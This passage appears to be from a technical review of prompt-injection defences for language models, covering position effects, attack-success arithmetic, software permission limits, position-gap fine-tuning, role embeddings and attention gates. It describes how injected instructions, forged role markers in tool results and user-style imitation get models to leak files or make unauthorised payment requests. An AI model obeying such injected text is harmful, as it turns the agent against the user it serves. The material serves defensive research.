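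Dilution in its simplest form can't fully explain why injected instructions succeed, because it weakens them too. Suppose that in one attention head the trusted instruction gets 20% of the attention and the injected line gets 10%. If added text halves both shares, the trusted instruction still gets twice as much as the injected line. For dilution to favour the attacker, it would have to weaken the trusted instruction, or the signs that the document is untrusted, more than it weakens the injected line.

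The fine-tuning may also not have taught the model how to handle inputs this long. To test the explanations, researchers could add harmless text only before the injected line, then only after it, and record what changes inside the model. Until someone does, a low attack success rate on short inputs is weak evidence that a defence will work on long ones.

### What one success in ten means to an attacker

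Suppose a sandwich lowers the ASR from 30% to 10%. An ordinary user would probably notice the improvement. An attacker can try again, and if each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each injection attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

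| ASR per try | At least one success in 20 tries | At least one success in 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 693 |

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack in 20 tries below 5%, a defender would need an ASR of about 0.26% per try. Only Gemma's sandwich result on InjecAgent comes near that, and its ASR there was just 1% without the defense.

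Real attempts aren't fully independent. If an attack fails because of something in a particular document, sending the same text again may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, an ASR of 10% could mean that the attack always works on one system in ten and never on the other nine, so repeating it wouldn't help. But an attacker can change the text, the document or the target, and one success may be enough to leak a password. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence or the model's replies, can do far better than a fixed one. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a filter that kept the ASR of fixed attacks on long contexts to 3.31% or less, but an attacker who knew the filter's algorithm and settings reached 23.20%.

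People can disagree about the same result because they face different risks. If a developer's documents occasionally contain a stray instruction, cutting the rate at which the model follows such instructions from 30% to 10% prevents two thirds of the errors. The same cut mostly just makes an attacker spend longer when the developer's agent reads email from strangers.

### A tendency is not a boundary

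Placement changes how strongly trusted and injected tokens influence the reply, but it doesn't block injected instructions the way a file permission blocks a program from reading a file. The attacker still controls the injected text and can make it longer than the trusted text, repeat it, or put it in several documents.

The causal mask prevents an injected line from changing the vectors the model computes for an earlier system prompt. But the tokens of the reply can attend to both the system prompt and the injected line, so which instruction the model follows depends on what it has learned.

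Moving the trusted instruction or adding a third copy of it can't guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions. Fine-tuning the model to treat some positions as more authoritative could lower the attack success rate further, but an injected instruction would still have some probability of success, which would depend on the text.

### Limits on what the agent may do

A developer can instead put the limit in the software around the model. Suppose the assistant in the running example can also send email. If the software lets it write only to the user's own address, an injected instruction to email anyone else will fail wherever it appears in the context, even if the model tries to follow it.

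In the memory attack, the reminder also told the agent to get the user's confirmation before acting on a saved rule in a way that could disclose information, but the model had to decide to ask. If the calendar software asked the user before sharing an event with a new address, the agent could not skip that step, whatever text was in its context, though a careless user could still approve the request.

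CaMeL is a more ambitious system of this kind. It fixes the sequence of actions based on the user's request and uses controls outside the model to restrict which data may go where. In tests by Wang and colleagues, no attack succeeded against it on AppWorld or Terminal-Bench. But it scored 33.7% on harmless AppWorld tasks, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent, and zero on harmless Terminal-Bench tasks. Resisting attacks has little value if the agent can't do its job. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may also have failed because the injected text never properly reached CaMeL's model.

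Limits enforced outside the model can also fail to stop attacks if they don't fit the agent. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL's main idea and Progent to agents that run shell commands. Progent allows only actions that a policy lists as necessary for the task. Across five models, neither adaptation measurably lowered the ASR. With Progent, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four models with usable data lost 64% to 75% of their score on the user's tasks.

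Such rules are hard to write for a shell, because the same few commands can serve the user or the attacker. If a task requires the agent to edit a configuration file, a rule that permits the edit may also permit a harmful one. The measure Nguyen and colleagues used may also hide some of the benefit of limits outside the model, because they counted an agent as compromised if the injected text influenced its actions or decisions, even when the attempt failed. Such limits can block the damage without changing what the model tries to do, so a fair test would also count how often the harm happened.

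An agent can cause harm through an action it is permitted to take. In one of the attacks by Wang and colleagues, the user wanted the agent to request $31 from a friend for dinner, and the attacker aimed to make it request $300 instead. A rule that allows payment requests to that friend would also allow the $300 request. The software would also have to check that the amount came from the user's own note rather than from text that someone else wrote.

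Some tasks have no such check. A program can confirm that a paper's rating is a number from 1 to 9, but it can't determine whether an 8 reflects the paper itself or an instruction hidden in it. For these tasks, the developer can only limit how the output is used, for instance by having a person read the paper before anyone accepts it.

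## Can position be trained into a marker of authority?

Further training could teach a model to use position to decide which instructions to obey. The model would learn that text in one range of positions comes from the developer and text in another range comes from someone else. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that fine-tuned models had already learned a crude version of this rule, which failed when harmless sentences came before the developer's instruction. They then tried to train models to use a better version.

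### Recognising a role or recognising an attack

A model can resist an injected instruction because it detects that the text comes from a source without authority, or because the wording resembles attacks it was trained on. Most tests can't distinguish these explanations, because they always put the attack in the untrusted part of the prompt.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 responds differently to the same instruction from a user and a developer. They fine-tuned the model on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training. In the test, each system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user then made one. The researchers also added a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions, either in the user's message or at the end of the developer's system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8%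 of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. Fine-tuning had removed most of the model's sensitivity to who gave the instruction, though refusing isn't clearly wrong, since a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is odd.

For their main experiments, they trained models only on harmless examples and tested them on attacks, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering attacks from training. The training set had about 2,300 examples with 50 system instructions. In each example, the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a request. For example, one system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical".

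The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and checked their findings on Gemma-2-9b-it. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce queries and keys. In the tests, the system message instructed the model to grant access only to a user who gave the right password. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. Extraction attacks are meant to make the model reveal its system message, and hijacking attacks to make it grant access.

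### The start-of-text shortcut

The table shows the percentage of attacks that Llama resisted.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | Harmless examples | With swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 |

The harmless examples helped a lot, but they also taught the model to judge authority by the type of task. For example, it obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, a task similar to those in the training set's system messages. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies hardly changed. So they added swapped examples to the training set, which produced the results in the last column.

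The improved model's training examples all had the task at the start of the system message. The model became much easier to fool when the researchers put general statements such as "You are an AI assistant" before the password rule. The same statements did less harm when they came after the rule.

A closer test used an attack that tries to make the reply begin with a particular word, such as "apple", when the system's rule calls for "Yes" or "No". With the rule at the start, the model resisted every attack. Adding a few sentences before the rule cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%, and adding more lowered it further, but slowly.

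The meaning of those sentences could have distracted the model, so the researchers also tried adding "empty" tokens, such as line breaks. In a third version, they added no tokens and only raised the rule's position IDs, as if it were further from the start. The rule gradually lost its influence in both of these versions.

Changing the IDs doesn't change the wording or the number of tokens, so neither meaning nor dilution can explain that result. This is strong causal evidence that position alone can affect which instruction a model obeys. But it comes from one kind of attack on a small fine-tuned model, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere.

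Wang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model treated the opening words as the privileged instruction and gave everything after them equal standing. When the prompt opened with "You are an AI assistant", the rule about passwords came later, so it would have had no advantage over the attack. They suggest that this shortcut was easy to learn because pretrained models already treat the first tokens differently, as attention sinks show, but see few role markers before chat training. The opening words in the fine-tuning examples always came from the developer, so training did not penalise a model for relying on them.

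A developer could train against this shortcut by adding general statements at random before the rule. The researchers found this helped, but they expect models to learn other shortcuts as long as the real signs of a role are weak.

### A gap in the position IDs

Their alternative, position-enhanced fine-tuning (PFT), makes the boundary between roles easier to detect. It leaves a gap of *d* position IDs between the system message and the user message, and keeps the tokens within each message in order. If the last system token has ID *k*, the first user token gets *k* + 1 + *d*. The researchers fine-tune the model with these IDs so it can learn what the gap means.

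Here is a shortened example with *d* = 512, in which each marker is one token:

| Token | Start | System marker | answer | in | English | End marker | User marker | answer | in | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ID | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| New ID | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 518 | 519 | 520 | 521 |

Neighbouring words in a message are still one position apart, but the distance from "English" to "French" has grown from 5 to 517. The gap adds no tokens, so it causes no dilution, but it puts the developer's rule in the system message 512 positions further from the reply. If an instruction's authority came from its nearness to the reply, the gap would weaken that rule.

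The gap also has an advantage over a written marker. The developer's software assigns the position IDs, so an attacker who can only write text can't forge them.

With RoPE, the gap may do little harm to the model's ordinary reading. At Llama 3's base of 500,000, 512 extra positions rotate the slowest pair of dimensions by less than a tenth of a degree, so a head that finds content through its slow pairs would hardly be affected. The same gap rotates a pair with a frequency of 0.01 radians per position by about 293 degrees, which gives the model a clear difference to learn from.

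### What the gap improved

The researchers tried gaps of 64 to 1,024 positions and used harmless validation data to choose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The next table gives the percentage of attacks the models resisted after training on the original harmless examples. "Tuned delimiters" means that the fine-tuning also adjusted the vectors of the role markers.

| Model and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned delimiters | Position gap |
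|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama, Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama, Tensor Trust extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama, Tensor Trust hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma, Gandalf Summarization | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma, Gandalf Ignore | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust extraction | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust hijacking | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap clearly helped both models resist Tensor Trust extraction. Llama's gain against hijacking, from 33% to 37%, could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points with 500 attacks. Its fall from 90% to 85% on Gandalf Summarization could also be due to chance, since that test had only 114 attacks. Tuning the delimiters made little difference.

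Training on the swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did. With those examples and no gap, Llama resisted 96% of extraction attacks and 72% of hijacking attacks, compared with 37% of hijacking attacks with the gap alone.

The researchers then combined the two methods and again put general statements before the rule. Models with a gap of 256 or 512 resisted more attacks than every alternative, including a model trained on prompts with such statements added at random. The gap therefore reduced the start-of-text shortcut without training examples designed to remove it.

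Ordinary performance changed little. When honest users gave right or wrong passwords, Llama's accuracy was 98% after ordinary fine-tuning, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512. Gemma scored 100% each time. On everyday tasks, the researchers measured the probability the original model assigned to the new model's replies, which also changed little. This is only a rough measure of quality, because a dull reply can be very probable.

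The position gap between roles may be a less reliable signal in long contexts. RoPE gives an attention head only the distance between two tokens, so the head can't easily distinguish a gap of 512 from 512 tokens of ordinary text. In a short prompt, only tokens on opposite sides of a role boundary are that far apart, but in a 9,000-token document, many tokens within the same role are too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues didn't test documents this long, or attackers who adapted to the gap.

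They also used only two roles. In the running example, the document and the user's question would both come after the gap, so the gap wouldn't distinguish them. The software would have to add another gap around the document, and the model would have to be trained on it.

### Marking every token

Other methods encode the role in each token's vector, so the role doesn't depend on the token's position. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add one of four learned vectors to every input token, depending on whether it belongs to system text, user text, outside data or the model's own output. The word "answer" then starts with a different vector in the system message than in a document. Delimiters mark the role in only a few tokens, and the researchers expect that signal to fade in a long context.

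After training on harmless data, Llama-2-13B resisted an average of 51% of attacks that used injected instructions, whether plain text or special delimiters marked the roles, and 66% with role vectors. When the training data included attacks, the model with delimiters resisted 99% of attacks that came at the end of the data. It resisted an average of 83% when the attacker put text at both the beginning and the end, compared with 90% for the model with role vectors. Training against attacks may have taught the models partly where to expect them, although the extra injected text could also have made the attacks stronger.

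In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from role vectors. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, adding these vectors worked little better on average than using delimiters with a prompt that explained them. A simple classifier could identify each token's role perfectly from the first layer of a model with role vectors, but by the later layers it was about as accurate as on a model with delimiters.

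ASIDE rotates the input vector of every data token by 90 degrees, splitting the vector into pairs and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). Unlike the rotation angle in RoPE, which depends on a token's position, this angle depends only on the token's role. After ordinary training without any attacks, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate on one benchmark of injections in text from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set of unfamiliar attacks, the average fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B.

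The rotation seems to cause the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave an injected instruction the unrotated vectors reserved for trusted text, the model followed it almost twice as often.

If role information fades through the layers, a designer could add it again at each one. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) did this in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. The success rate of gradient-based attacks, which use the model's own weights to improve the injected text, was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with earlier methods that added the role only at the input.

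### How much authority a delimiter carries

Delimiters had little effect in these comparisons, but they can give text a lot of authority in a chat model. An attacker can put fake role markers in a tool result. The developer's tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, may then convert each fake marker into the real reserved token or into several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared these two encodings of identical text in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. Using ordinary tokens lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 points on three of four open model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the imitation by reasoning about the text. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points.

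Encoding markers as ordinary tokens is therefore worth doing, but attackers can still get around it. On three of the four families, attackers who searched the vocabulary found ordinary tokens whose vectors were close to those of reserved tokens. The usual software option also covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special, and in 33 of the 67 configurations the researchers examined, it missed the markers around tool results, which are the text an agent has most reason to distrust.

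### Models also judge a role by style

Even a perfect delimiter works only if the model uses it to identify who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer this from the style of the text as well as from its role tags.

Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in the tags of different roles and trained a classifier to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then applied it to real conversations in which they had put user-written text inside tool tags. In four open models, that text still scored 76% to 88% as user text.

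These scores were related to what the models did. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected command had the lowest user scores and 70% when it had the highest. Another test used text that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning. Rewriting the same argument in a different style lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 10%.

They also found that position can outweigh tags. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100, and gave the resulting text to gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text near the start scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system message scored about 5%. This suggests that gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that OpenAI trained to rank roles, had learned something like the start-of-text shortcut.

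A low score doesn't mean the model will disobey the system message. In the earlier tests of conflicting instructions, the larger gpt-oss-120b followed a developer message more often when that message came last. But the scores do partly predict which instruction a model will follow. Ye and colleagues used them to rank 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions by how likely the model was to follow the user's. Given one prompt where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it didn't, the scores ranked the first higher 74% of the time, compared with 59% for token count.

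More recent models can make the same mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues put requests that imitated the format and style of a user message into tool results. They compared how often models followed these requests with how often models followed the same requests from a real user.

| Model | Real user | Imitation in a tool result |
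|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the imitation about two thirds as often as the real user, while the other models obeyed both almost equally often. The attacker could put any characters into a tool result, but a real product might filter some of them out.

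A model could avoid the error by looking back to the last genuine role marker, and Edelman and colleagues argue that a two-layer transformer could do this. But in normal training data, style and formatting that can be imitated identify the speaker almost as well, so nothing forces a model to learn the reliable method. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist content-based attacks, it remained vulnerable to forged structure. They point out that the studies of position gaps and role vectors didn't test forged markers.

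### Tests on larger and newer models

Some methods that mark roles inside the network have now been tried on larger models. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested learned attention gates on Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b. The developer's software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and each head learns how much to reduce its attention to tokens with each label. If a head divided its attention equally between a trusted request and an injected one, a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text would reduce the injected request's share from 50% to about 9%. Other heads can still attend to the document normally.

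The researchers attacked these models with injections from another model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to write successful ones. The table gives the highest ASR they found, as a percentage. SecAlign is the fine-tuning method used to train Meta-SecAlign.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97 | 85 | 10 |

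The gates lowered the ASR far more than SecAlign did, but these figures may overstate the gates' effectiveness. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b had few successes to learn from, and attackers trained on the SecAlign models did better against the gates. Attackers with access to the model's weights still reached an ASR of 50% against the gated gpt-oss-20b, though they needed about three times as much computation as without the gates.

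ASIDE had worked on small models answering single questions, but with it the newer gpt-oss-20b completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, because it mostly failed to produce usable tool calls. ASIDE also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 68% to 52% when the prompt included five worked examples. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the lower score came from fine-tuning the whole model on simple one-turn examples.

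Shilov and colleagues didn't include position gaps in their comparison. The evidence that gaps work still comes from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024. It shows that a model can learn to treat position as a sign of who is speaking, and that this can make some attacks fail more often. No one has tested whether a large current model would keep doing this through a long document, against an attacker who knows about the gap.
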